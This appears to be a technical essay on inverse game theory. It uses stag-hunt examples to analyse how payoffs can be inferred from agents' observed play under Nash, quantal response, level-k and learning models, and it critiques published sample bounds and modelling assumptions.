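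With a tolerance α, rare actions no longer cause a jump. If the partner always hunts stag and a hunter hunts hare with probability π, she could gain π(A − B) by always hunting stag, so the condition is A − B ≤ α/π. For π = 0.001 and α = 0.01, the limit is 10, which excludes nothing, since payoffs between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2.

The limit starts to matter when π reaches α/2. With α = 0.01, the limit is 2 at π = 0.005 and 1.67 at π = 0.006, so a change of 0.001 in her probability of taking the action moves the edge of the set by 0.33. Near this point, an error of ε in the edge corresponds to an error of about εα/4 in π. After N observations, the observed frequency of an action with probability α/2 has a standard error of about √(α/(2N)). Setting this equal to εα/4 gives N = 8/(ε²α), or 80,000 observations for α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1.

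A simpler analysis would give α² in the denominator instead of α. When the true payoffs violate the tolerance under the estimated strategies, the proof shrinks all of a player's payoffs by the same factor until the gain from deviating falls to α. The shrinkage is proportional to the error in the player's average payoff, divided by α. If this error were of order 1/√N, the observer would need about 1/(ε²α²) observations. But a player who loses at most α can put a probability of at most α/2 on actions that lose her the maximum of 2. The observed frequencies of such rare actions fluctuate by only about √(α/N), which removes one factor of α.

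An observer who believes the players are in an exact equilibrium can still estimate the set with a positive α, because that set also contains the true payoffs. The answer is less precise, but she can obtain it from a finite number of demonstrations.

Freihaut and Ramponi avoid the problem in their result for Nash demonstrators by assuming that the equilibrium is pure. Seeing each agent act once in each state then reveals the whole joint policy. Nearly all the remaining observations go into estimating the transition probabilities.

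### The error bound for quantal response play

In a quantal response equilibrium, agents play every action with positive probability, so the observer doesn't need to decide which actions have probability zero. But her estimate now depends on how often each action occurs. For two agents with policies μ and ν, Freihaut and Ramponi's Theorem 3.7 bounds the error in agent 1's reward by

|R(s, a, b) − R̂(s, a, b)| ≤ [ λ |log μ(a | s) − log μ̂(a | s)| + γ max |Σ V(s′)(P − P̂)(s′ | s, a, b′)| + Rmax Σ |ν(b′ | s) − ν̂(b′ | s)| ] / (ν(b | s) ν̂(b | s)),

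where hats mark estimates, the first sum runs over next states s′, the maximum is over agent 2's actions b′, and the last sum runs over those actions. The reward R̂ comes from the formula for quantal response play, with the same function V and the same freely chosen rewards as R. The three terms are the errors in agent 1's own policy, in the transition probabilities and in the other agent's policy.

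The bound omits one effect of an error in ν̂. Even when the observer knows the transition probabilities exactly, so that the middle term is 0, the error changes agent 1's chances of reaching each next state and therefore the expected future value. Replacing Rmax in the last term with Rmax + γ max |V| accounts for this. Since V can be about 1/(1 − γ) times as large as a single reward, the correction matters most when γ is close to 1.

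The division by ν(b | s) and ν̂(b | s), by contrast, makes the bound much larger than it has to be. In the stag hunt at λ = 1, each hunter hunts stag 94.06% of the time. Suppose the observer knows this for hunter 2 but estimates 95% for hunter 1. To fit this estimate, hunter 1's average payoff from hare has to fall by log(0.0594/0.05) ≈ 0.17. The formula changes only one payoff. If that payoff is D, which counts only on the 5.94% of days when hunter 2 hunts hare, it has to fall by 0.17/0.0594 ≈ 2.9. Lowering both B and D by 0.17 has the same effect. The Hausdorff distance depends only on the nearest reward, so changing a whole row equally makes the division unnecessary, as long as the rewards stay within their allowed range.

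### The sample bound and what it assumes

From the error bound, Freihaut and Ramponi derive that their regularized criterion holds with high probability after about

γ² Rmax² |S||A||B| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴)

samples, up to constants and logarithms. Here Δ is a lower limit on the probability with which either agent takes any action in any state. For the size of the stag hunt Markov game, with four states, two actions per agent, Rmax = 3 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives about 19 million samples at ε = 1, even if both agents play uniformly.

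Δ dominates when play is far from uniform. In the ordinary stag hunt, 1/Δ⁴ is about 80,000 at λ = 1 and about 10²⁶ at λ = 0.2. Much of this dependence on Δ comes from the division above. Spreading the correction instead makes the number of samples needed for agent 1's own policy grow only as 1/Δ, because the error in log μ̂(a) is about 1/√(Nμ(a)).

The formula also can't be right when γ is small, since it gives zero samples at γ = 0. In a one-shot game, the observer doesn't need transition probabilities, but she still has to estimate the policies. The proof multiplies all the error terms by γ, although only the terms about the future should have that factor. It also drops λ from the term for agent 1's own policy, so the formula leaves out the extra samples needed at a high temperature.

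The theorem assumes a generative model, a simulator that lets the observer choose any state and joint action and sample the next state. She must also see what the demonstrators do in every state. A recording gives her neither, because it covers only the states the demonstrators reach and mostly the actions they prefer. Freihaut and Ramponi note that this assumption is common in early theoretical work and leave learning from a fixed recording to future research.

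The procedure samples every joint action in every state, so the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 20 agents and two actions each, there are over a million joint actions per state. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that learning a Nash equilibrium can also take exponentially many samples in the worst case.

The inverse problem doesn't seem to require this, though, because the feasible set depends on the transition probabilities only through the averages P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ). The observer can estimate each average by drawing the other agents' actions from their recorded play, adding the action aᵢ and sampling the next state from the simulator. She then needs to sample only 40 agent-action pairs per state.

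### Confidence sets

The simple procedure can fail in quantal response play when the observer also assumes a payoff structure, because this can leave more equations than unknowns. In matching pennies at λ = 1 with an unknown stake k, for example, every k fits the agents' uniform play. If the observer sees each agent play its first action with frequency 0.505 over 10,000 rounds, an ordinary sampling error, agent 1's equation becomes 0.02k = 0.02 and agent 2's becomes −0.02k = 0.02. No k satisfies both, so the estimated set is empty.

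*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* therefore allows the equations to hold approximately. Its confidence set contains every weight vector θ whose squared length is at most M and whose squared errors in the equations sum to at most a threshold κ. In the example, the squared errors sum to 0.0008(k² + 1), so if κ is at least 0.0008(M + 1), the set includes every k with k² ≤ M, as it should.

The paper chooses κ so that the confidence set contains the whole feasible set with high probability. This κ shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the Hausdorff distance between the two sets is of order √κ. With m and n actions, this gives

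√( (m² + n² + (m + n) log(1/δ)) / N ),

so halving the error takes four times as many observations. The formula hides a constant that depends on the game. One part of κ is proportional to (λ/Δ)², so the constant can be very large when agents rarely play some actions.

For zero-sum Markov games, the observer has recordings of T complete episodes, and the error shrinks as 1/√T up to logarithmic factors. She doesn't need a simulator, but the demonstrators must visit every state with at least a minimum probability at every stage. The paper can relax this requirement by also assuming that the policies follow a logit formula with known features, which lets the observer pool data from different states. The conference slides for *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* list general-sum and nonlinear games as future work.

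### Temperature and precision

The cost of a high temperature is easiest to see with two actions. If one action pays d more than the other, the observer estimates d as λ times the log-odds of the observed frequencies. Let h be the probability of the worse action. The standard error of her estimate is

λ / √(N h(1 − h)).

Near uniform play, h is 1/2 and the error is 2λ/√N. Reducing the error to 0.1 then takes 1,600 observations at λ = 2 and 40,000 at λ = 10.

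Low temperatures are also costly, because the worse action becomes rare. For a hunter whose partner always hunts stag, d = 3, and the numbers for a standard error of 0.1 are:

| λ | Share of days she hunts hare | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00003% | 13 million |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 2,200 |
| 1.25 | 8.3% | 2,050 |
| 2 | 18% | 2,700 |
| 10 | 43% | 41,000 |

To reach a standard error of ε, the observer needs to see the worse action at least (λ/ε)² times. For an error of 0.1, that is four times at λ = 0.2 and 10,000 times at λ = 10. But the worse action is so rare at λ = 0.2 that seeing it four times takes 13 million days. The observer needs the fewest days at a temperature of about 0.42d, which is 1.25 here.

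In practice, an observer at λ = 0.2 will never see the hunter hunt hare. The estimated frequency is then 0, and the formula gives an infinite payoff difference. After 1,000 days without a hare, she can say that the probability of hunting hare is probably below 0.3%, and therefore that A − B is at least 0.2 × log(997/3) ≈ 1.2. As with Nash play, she has only an inequality, though a stronger one than A ≥ B.

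Lowering the regularization parameter λ makes rare actions rarer and so reduces Δ, contrary to the suggestion in Freihaut and Ramponi's appendix that a small λ helps keep Δ large. Raising λ does increase Δ, but only up to one over the number of actions, while the error from λ keeps growing.

The temperature that makes the equilibrium unique may be far from the one that makes the rewards easy to estimate. In the ordinary stag hunt, the equilibrium is unique above λ = 0.28, so the observer can have both uniqueness and a reasonably precise estimate. But in the stag hunt Markov game, it is unique only above 5.75 when γ = 0.9 and above about 51 when γ = 0.99. Play is close to uniform at these thresholds, so estimating the difference between two action values with an error of 0.1 takes about 13,000 observations of the starting state when γ = 0.9 and a million when γ = 0.99. At λ = 100, which guarantees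 uniqueness in every two-agent game with rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, it takes 4 million.

If the environment and the temperature stay the same as in the demonstrations, the observer predicts behaviour equally well at λ = 2 and at λ = 10, despite the less precise payoff estimates at λ = 10. An error in a payoff difference changes the predicted action probabilities by at most that error divided by 4λ. With an error of 2λ/√N, this bound is 1/(2√N) at any temperature.

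But if a designer uses the rewards to train agents that maximize almost exactly, the full error affects which actions they choose. With 1,600 observations at λ = 10, the standard error is 0.5, so if one action is better by 0.4, the estimate will rank the two actions in the wrong order about one time in five.

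## What entropy regularization assumes about the demonstrators

In the stag hunt data from the February 2025 preprint, hunter 1 hunts stag 78.4% of the time and hunter 2 does so 89.4% of the time. Because hunter 1 uses both actions, an observer who assumes Nash play infers that they give her the same expected payoff, so 0.894 (A − B) = 0.106 (D − C). An observer who assumes quantal response with a temperature of 2 infers that hunter 1's expected payoff is about 2.6 higher from stag than from hare, as it is under the true payoffs (3, 0, 0, 1).

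If the observer also knows that the hunters have the same payoffs, the Nash reading of hunter 2 adds the equation 0.784 (A − B) = 0.216 (D − C). Both equations hold only if A = B and D = C, so the observer would conclude that neither hunter cares which animal they hunt.

The frequencies alone don't determine which reading is right. The quantal response reading is more informative because it assumes a specific kind of randomness, and each part of that assumption can be false.

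### Known temperatures

Suppose the observer doesn't know the hunters' temperatures, which are really 2 and 1, and sets both to 1. The equations for the symmetric game become

0.894 (A − B) − 0.106 (D − C) = log(0.784/0.216) ≈ 1.29,

0.784 (A − B) − 0.216 (D − C) = log(0.894/0.106) ≈ 2.13.

The inferred payoffs give A − B ≈ 0.5 and D − C ≈ −8, while the true values are 3 and 1. Under the inferred payoffs, hunting stag is better whatever the partner does, so both hunting hare is no longer a Nash equilibrium and there is no coordination problem.

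The mistake arises because hunter 2 makes fewer errors than hunter 1, so she hunts stag more often even though her partner is less reliable. An observer who thinks both hunters are equally error-prone has to explain the difference through payoffs, and therefore infers that stag is worth most to a hunter whose partner doesn't help.

A much smaller mistake has the same effect. The table keeps hunter 2's temperature at its true value of 1 and varies the value assumed for hunter 1 (the results use unrounded probabilities):

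| Assumed temperature of hunter 1 | A − B | D − C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −8.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | −3.6 |
| 1.8 | 2.5 | −0.8 |
| 2 (true) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

Any value between about 0.81 and 1.89 makes stag dominant. The estimate is this sensitive because the two hunters' frequencies are close, so the two equations are nearly the same.

With the wrong temperatures, the equilibrium is also no longer unique. At temperatures of 2 and 1, the observed play is the only quantal response equilibrium of the true game. In the recovered game, the hunters have the same payoffs and the same temperature, so swapping their strategies gives a second equilibrium, and in a third both hunt stag about 84% of the time.

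If the observer gets both temperatures wrong by the same factor, the error matters little. Assuming 4 and 2 gives A − B = 6 and D − C = 2, which doubles the payoff differences of the true game and leaves its Nash equilibria unchanged. The ratio between the temperatures matters here because the observer combines the two hunters' behaviour. If she assumes nothing linking their payoffs, each hunter's temperature only rescales that hunter's own payoffs.

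### Estimating the temperature with the reward

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* estimates the temperature from the same data as the reward, for two-player zero-sum games in which both agents have the same temperature τ and the payoff is a weighted sum of known features. The logit equations determine only the ratio of the weights θ to the temperature, θ/τ. The method separates θ from τ by assuming that the weight vector has a known length, which we can take to be 1:

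1. Estimate both agents' policies from the frequencies of their actions.
2. Solve the logit equations for θ/τ by least squares.
3. Divide 1 by the length of the solution to get τ, and multiply the solution by τ to get θ.

This gives a unique answer if the equations have rank d, the number of features, and the agents don't both play uniformly. Uniform play would imply that θ/τ is zero, and multiplying zero by any temperature τ can't give a θ of length 1.

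In the paper's simulations of random games with ten actions per agent, five features and a true temperature of 2, the joint estimate from 10,000 samples had an average error of 0.12. When the temperature was fixed in advance instead, the error was 0.14 at the true value, 0.50 at 1 and 1.04 at 4. The last two errors are almost exactly what rescaling produces, because halving a vector of length 1 moves it by 0.5 and doubling it moves it by 1. The joint estimate did slightly better than the method with the true temperature because it used the true length of θ. It needs no prior knowledge of the temperature, but it needs equivalent knowledge of the stakes.

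If the assumed length is wrong by some factor, the estimated temperature and rewards are wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights of the features stay correct. The estimates can still predict behaviour in games made of the same features at the same temperature, but not when someone adds a payment of known size.

Suppose two hunters play the ordinary stag hunt at λ = 1, so that each hunts stag 94% of the time and stag pays 2.76 more than hare. One observer infers the correct payoffs and temperature, and a second infers values twice as large. A village then charges one hunter a fee of 1 for each day she hunts stag. If her partner's behaviour doesn't change, the first observer predicts log-odds of 2.76 − 1 = 1.76, or 85% stag, and the second predicts (5.52 − 1)/2 = 2.26, or 91%.

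The fee can also be used to measure the temperature λ. If the partner's behaviour stays the same, a fee of 1 lowers the hunter's log-odds by 1/λ, so comparing her behaviour before and after the fee gives λ without any assumption about the size of her other payoffs. An observer who has only a recording can do the same if a payment changed by a known amount during it.

Two agents with different temperatures would need a further extension. In a zero-sum game, the equations remain linear if each agent has her own temperature, so with enough actions relative to features they can also determine the ratio of the two temperatures. The symmetric stag hunt has only two equations, which can't determine the ratio because each ratio gives its own solution for A − B and D − C.

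### Errors that follow the logit formula

The logit formula also describes an agent who misjudges payoffs by adding a random error to each one, then takes the action with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale λ, her choice probabilities are exactly the logit ones. Other error distributions give other formulas. Because the errors are independent even for similar actions, adding a near-copy of an action raises the total probability that she chooses one of the two.

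Suppose hares live by the river, in the field and in the wood, and a hunter who hunts hare gets the same payoff in all three places. Nothing has changed except the list of actions, which now has four entries instead of two. At λ = 1, hunters who choose between stag and hare hunt stag 94% of the time. With four actions, the equilibrium condition becomes

log(x/(1 − x)) = 4x − 1 − log 3,

and its only solution is x = 1/4. The hunters now spend three days in four on hare, because each copy of the action has its own error and so another chance of looking best.

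The inverse problem has the same dependence. Suppose the hunters first choose between stag and hare, and those who choose hare then pick one of three places at random. An observer who lists all four actions sees stag 94.06% of the time and each kind of hare 1.98% of the time. She infers that the payoff from stag is log(0.9406/0.0198) ≈ 3.86 higher than the payoff from hare, but the true difference is 2.76. Listing n copies of an action lowers its inferred payoff by λ log n. One remedy is a nested formula, in which the agent first chooses a kind of action and then a variant, but the observer has to know which actions the agents regard as variants.

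Allowing any distribution of errors would avoid assuming the wrong one, but the model could then fit any behaviour. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) showed that quantal response equilibrium can rationalize any distribution of behaviour in any one-shot game, even under strong restrictions on the errors. For example, suppose a hunter's partner always hunts stag, so stag pays her 3 more than hare. On 80% of days she overestimates hare by 4, and on the other 20% she underestimates it by 16. Her errors average zero, yet she hunts hare on 80% of days. An observer who allows such errors learns nothing about payoffs from how often players choose each action, and a good fit is no evidence for the model.

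Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) responded in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* by restricting the response function directly. According to the list of conditions in *S Equilibrium* (2023), a regular response gives every action positive probability, changes continuously with the payoffs, makes an action more likely when its payoff rises, and makes better actions more likely than worse ones. The hunter in the example violates the last condition.

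Regularity restores some inference, but much less than the logit formula provides. If two hunters hunt stag 94% of the time, an observer can conclude that stag has the higher average payoff, so 0.94 (A − B) > 0.06 (D − C). The logit formula with an unknown temperature gives the same half-plane. Duplicate actions remain a problem. Any regular response function plays actions with equal payoffs equally often, so if stag and three kinds of hare all have the same payoff, hunting stag a quarter of the time is an equilibrium for every such function.

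Assuming a regular response function also doesn't prevent her from misjudging differences between agents. Suppose she assumes that the hunters from the preprint have the same payoffs and the same regular response function, whatever its form. Hunter 2 hunts stag more often, so she infers that stag's advantage is larger for Hunter 2, even though Hunter 2's partner hunts stag less. This implies that (A − B) + (D − C) is negative, when its true value is 4. Her error therefore comes from assuming that the hunters are equally precise and doesn't depend on the logit formula.

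Regularity does remove some of the false equilibria that cause trouble under Nash play. *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) points out that data that fit a regular model can come close to only some of a game's Nash equilibria. In the second altered stag hunt, with payoffs (2, 2, −1, −10), it is a Nash equilibrium for one hunter to hunt stag and the other hare. With a regular response, each hunter's partner hunts hare at least occasionally, which makes stag strictly better, so each hunter hunts stag more than half the time. Their play therefore can't approach that equilibrium, however precise they become.

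### Evidence from laboratory games

*Empirical Equilibrium* describes regular quantal response as a popular model for experimental data and cites extensive evidence that it fits. But *S Equilibrium* reports a game in which most observed choices were the same action, a pattern that no regular response function produces in equilibrium.

A model that predicts choices well from known payoffs may still be poor at recovering payoffs from choices. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, tested recovery directly. The data came from 108 sessions in which people repeatedly played games with two actions each, run by the economists Selten and Chmura. Each game had a single Nash equilibrium, in mixed strategies. Noti hid one of the eight payoffs at a time, estimated it from the players' action frequencies and the other seven payoffs, and compared the estimate with the true number.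 The typical errors (root mean squared) were:

| Assumption about the players | Error |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 2.82 |
| Action-sampling equilibrium | 2.39 |
| Quantal regret | 2.32 |

In an action-sampling equilibrium, each player remembers a sample of her opponents' past actions and plays the best reply to it. Quantal regret assumes only that players tend to act in ways that leave them little regret about the actions they could have played instead, and doesn't require them to be in equilibrium.

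Quantal response reduced the error of the Nash method by about 17%, and two rival assumptions did better. Noti found that the four behavioural equilibrium methods came close to the true payoff more often than quantal regret, but also made some very large errors. For the quantal response method, a likely cause of these errors is that the formula for the hidden payoff divides by the frequency of the opponent's action, as in Freihaut and Ramponi's Lemma 3.6.

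The test favored quantal response by setting its rationality parameter to 1.05, the value that best fitted the choices in these same games when the payoffs were known. An observer who wants to learn the payoffs doesn't have that value. The test also left out the hardest part of the inverse problem, because only one payoff was missing and each game had only one Nash equilibrium. It therefore provides no evidence about coordination games.

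### Agents who value randomness

In a one-shot game, it makes no difference whether agents make errors or enjoy variety, since both lead to the logit formula. Laboratory data from such games therefore can't distinguish the two. In a Markov game, the difference matters, because the entropy bonus becomes part of the value of future states. If a state offers n actions that are all worth Q, its regularized value is

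λ log(n exp(Q/λ)) = Q + λ log n.

An agent who values variety gains λ log n from having n equally good options and will give up reward to get them.

Suppose a hunter must choose a valley or a forest to live in permanently. The valley has one path and the forest has ten, all leading to the same daily catch. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, a hunter who values variety gets a bonus of log 10 ≈ 2.3 per day in the forest, a discounted total of 23, and almost always chooses the forest. A hunter who only makes errors has no reason to prefer either place and chooses each half the time.

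An observer who watches the error-prone hunter but assumes an entropy bonus has to explain why the hunter doesn't rush to the forest. The observer concludes that the catch there is worth 2.3 less per day. An agent trained on this reward without a bonus will always avoid the forest, although the two places are equally good.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, model such error-prone agents in games with several stages. At each decision, an agent compares the expected payoffs of her actions, which account for the mistakes that she and others will make later but include no bonus for randomness, and chooses according to a logit formula.

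If a reward explains the observed play when agents receive the bonus, then adding the bonus λH(π(· | s)) to the reward for every action in state s gives a reward that explains the same play for agents who only make errors. The value of each state without a bonus then equals its old value with one, and all the action values in a state rise by the same amount, so the logit probabilities don't change. An observer who wrongly assumes a bonus therefore underestimates the reward in each state by λ times the entropy of the agent's play there. This does no harm if the entropy is the same everywhere, but otherwise it distorts her comparison between states where agents behave predictably and states where they don't.

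At the high temperatures that guarantee a unique equilibrium, the distortion can exceed the rewards. For two agents, rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the general guarantee required λ > 100. At λ = 100, a state with two equally good actions is worth 69 more per step than a state with one, although no reward exceeds 1. The abstract of Freihaut and Ramponi's paper describes regularized games as "preserving strategic incentives", but an entropy bonus of this size gives agents a strong incentive unrelated to their rewards.

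For some artificial agents, the assumption is true by construction. Developers of multi-agent systems often train agents with an entropy bonus to stabilize learning and encourage exploration, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* notes. An observer of such agents may know the temperature, but she still needs to check that they act as they did in training. If they always take their most probable action when deployed, the recording contains no randomness to invert.

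### Correct beliefs

Agents in a quantal response equilibrium can make mistakes about which action is best, but they have correct beliefs about how the others behave. Suppose a hunter with λ = 1 expects her partner to hunt stag half the time. Stag then seems to pay 4 × 1/2 − 1 = 1 more than hare, and she hunts stag 73% of the time. If her partner in fact always hunts hare, an observer who assumes her beliefs are correct will infer that C − D = log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, so that she prefers hunting stag alone to hunting hare. Her true payoffs have C − D = −1, so she actually prefers hare when her partner hunts hare.

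This hunter follows the simplest version of a model called level-k reasoning. A level-0 agent chooses at random, a level-1 agent responds to level-0 agents, a level-2 agent responds to level-1 agents, and so on. If the responses are logit, the stag hunt at λ = 1 gives the following frequencies of hunting stag:

| Level | Hunts stag |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 3 | 92% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 94% |

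Two level-1 hunters who meet would each hunt stag 73% of the time. An observer who assumes equilibrium would conclude that 0.73 (A − B) − 0.27 (D − C) = 1, but the left side is 1.9 under the true payoffs.

In *Beyond Equilibrium*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2010) compared models of this kind on experiments in which people had no chance to learn each game, and found that quantal level-k predicted behaviour best. Correct beliefs are more plausible in the games that Noti used, which the players in a session could repeat 200 times. Even there, the action-sampling model, in which players respond to a limited memory of their opponents' play, recovered the payoffs more accurately.

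Limited memory changes the inference even if beliefs are right on average. Suppose each hunter recalls one past day at random and plays the best response to her partner's action that day. She then hunts stag as often as her partner does, for any payoffs with A > B and D > C. Her frequencies therefore carry no information about how much she values a stag, but the logit formula would still give an estimate.

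Reasoning alone may not lead agents to correct beliefs. *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations* (Liu and Maccheroni, 2021) examines players who are rational, believe that the others are rational, and hold beliefs consistent with the true distribution of individual quirks. Every quantal response equilibrium is compatible with these assumptions, but they imply equilibrium only under further conditions.

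The stag hunt suggests that such conditions must leave each player only one reasonable expectation about the others. At λ = 1, a hunter hunts stag 27% of the time if she is certain that her partner will hunt hare, and 95% of the time if she is certain that her partner will hunt stag. Her partner can work this out and so hunts stag between 52% and 94% of the time. Repeating the argument narrows the range to the equilibrium, 94%. At λ = 0.2, the same reasoning only narrows the range to between 0.8% and almost 100%. One hunter may then expect the stag equilibrium and the other the hare equilibrium, so that day after day one hunts stag while the other hunts hare, though neither has reasoned badly. An observer who took this mismatch for an equilibrium would infer the wrong payoffs for both.

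*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds the agents' beliefs into the model. Each agent gives a logit response to the average value of her actions under her own prediction of the others' behaviour. If the predictions are correct, this is a quantal response equilibrium, and if each agent predicts that the others reason one level less than she does, it is level-k reasoning. For each agent, Zhang and colleagues look for a reward compatible with the data, meaning one that makes the actions she took more likely than the alternatives, given her beliefs. They don't claim that it is the true reward. They applied the method to recordings of animals foraging together and inferred different rewards for leaders and followers.

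But a recording doesn't show what the agents believe. To estimate rewards, Zhang and colleagues set each agent's beliefs equal to the others' observed behaviour, which again assumes that the beliefs are correct. The method would still misread the hunter who expects a coin toss. An observer could avoid this by asking the agents for their predictions, or by choosing situations in which she controls what they know about each other.

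### Independent choices

The logit equations average an agent's payoffs over the others' overall frequencies, which is correct only if the others' actions don't vary with her own. Suppose two hunters at λ = 0.2 hunt stag practically every day, except that storms force both to hunt hare near home on a tenth of the days. Each hunts stag 90% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the storms concludes that

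0.9 (A − B) − 0.1 (D − C) = 0.2 × log 9 ≈ 0.44,

although the true payoffs make the left side 2.6. She has mistaken bad weather for a weak preference.

An observer can test this assumption more easily than the others. If the hunters chose independently, they would mismatch on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of days, so a hundred days without a mismatch would be nearly impossible. The observer can fix the problem by finding out what both hunters were responding to and including it in the state. Clear days and stormy days then have separate equations, and the hunters' choices are independent within each.

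If the agents respond to a signal that the observer can't record, such as a conversation each morning, she can detect the correlation in their actions but can't divide the data by signal. She then has to use a model that allows correlated actions, such as correlated equilibrium.

### One equilibrium throughout the recording

Pooling data from pairs of agents that have settled on different equilibria can rule out the true rewards, and so can data from a single pair that hasn't settled on any. Suppose each hunter at λ = 1 gives a logit response to what her partner did the day before. She hunts stag with probability 95% if her partner hunted stag and 27% if her partner hunted hare. In the long run, each hunts stag 85% of the time. An observer who assumes equilibrium concludes that 0.85 (A − B) − 0.15 (D − C) = log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.7, but the true value of the left side is 2.4.

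The problem is visible in the order of the days, because a hunter is far more likely to hunt stag the day after her partner did. The test for independence doesn't detect it. Each hunter responds to what happened the day before, so in the long run their choices on the same day are independent, and they mismatch as often as an independent pair would.

Once the observer looks at the order, she can learn more from the recording than from an equilibrium. The 95% gives A − B = log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 3 and the 27% gives D − C = log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, so she recovers the whole game up to the harmless constants. An agent who is still learning responds to different situations over time, and each one provides a new equation, much as a new opponent would.

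*DIML* (An and Du, 2026) uses this idea to recover an unknown rule that turns joint actions into payoffs, such as a platform's fees or a city's tolls. Each simulated agent keeps a running score for every action. After each round, it updates the scores with what each action would have earned against the others' actual choices, then picks an action by the logit formula. The method searches for the payoff rule that makes the recorded sequence of actions most likely. The paper proves that, with logit responses, differences between payoffs can be identified from the data, and reports that the method recovered them in simulations with up to a hundred agents.

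The method replaces the assumption of equilibrium with an assumption about learning. It takes the temperature and the speed at which agents update their scores as given, and it still treats agents' choices as independent given their current scores. The hunters above fit the model with the fastest possible updating, in which yesterday's outcome replaces all earlier ones. An observer who assumed slow updating would expect a hunter's behaviour to change little from one day to the next. To explain swings between 95% and 27%, she would have to infer payoffs much larger than the hunters' real ones.
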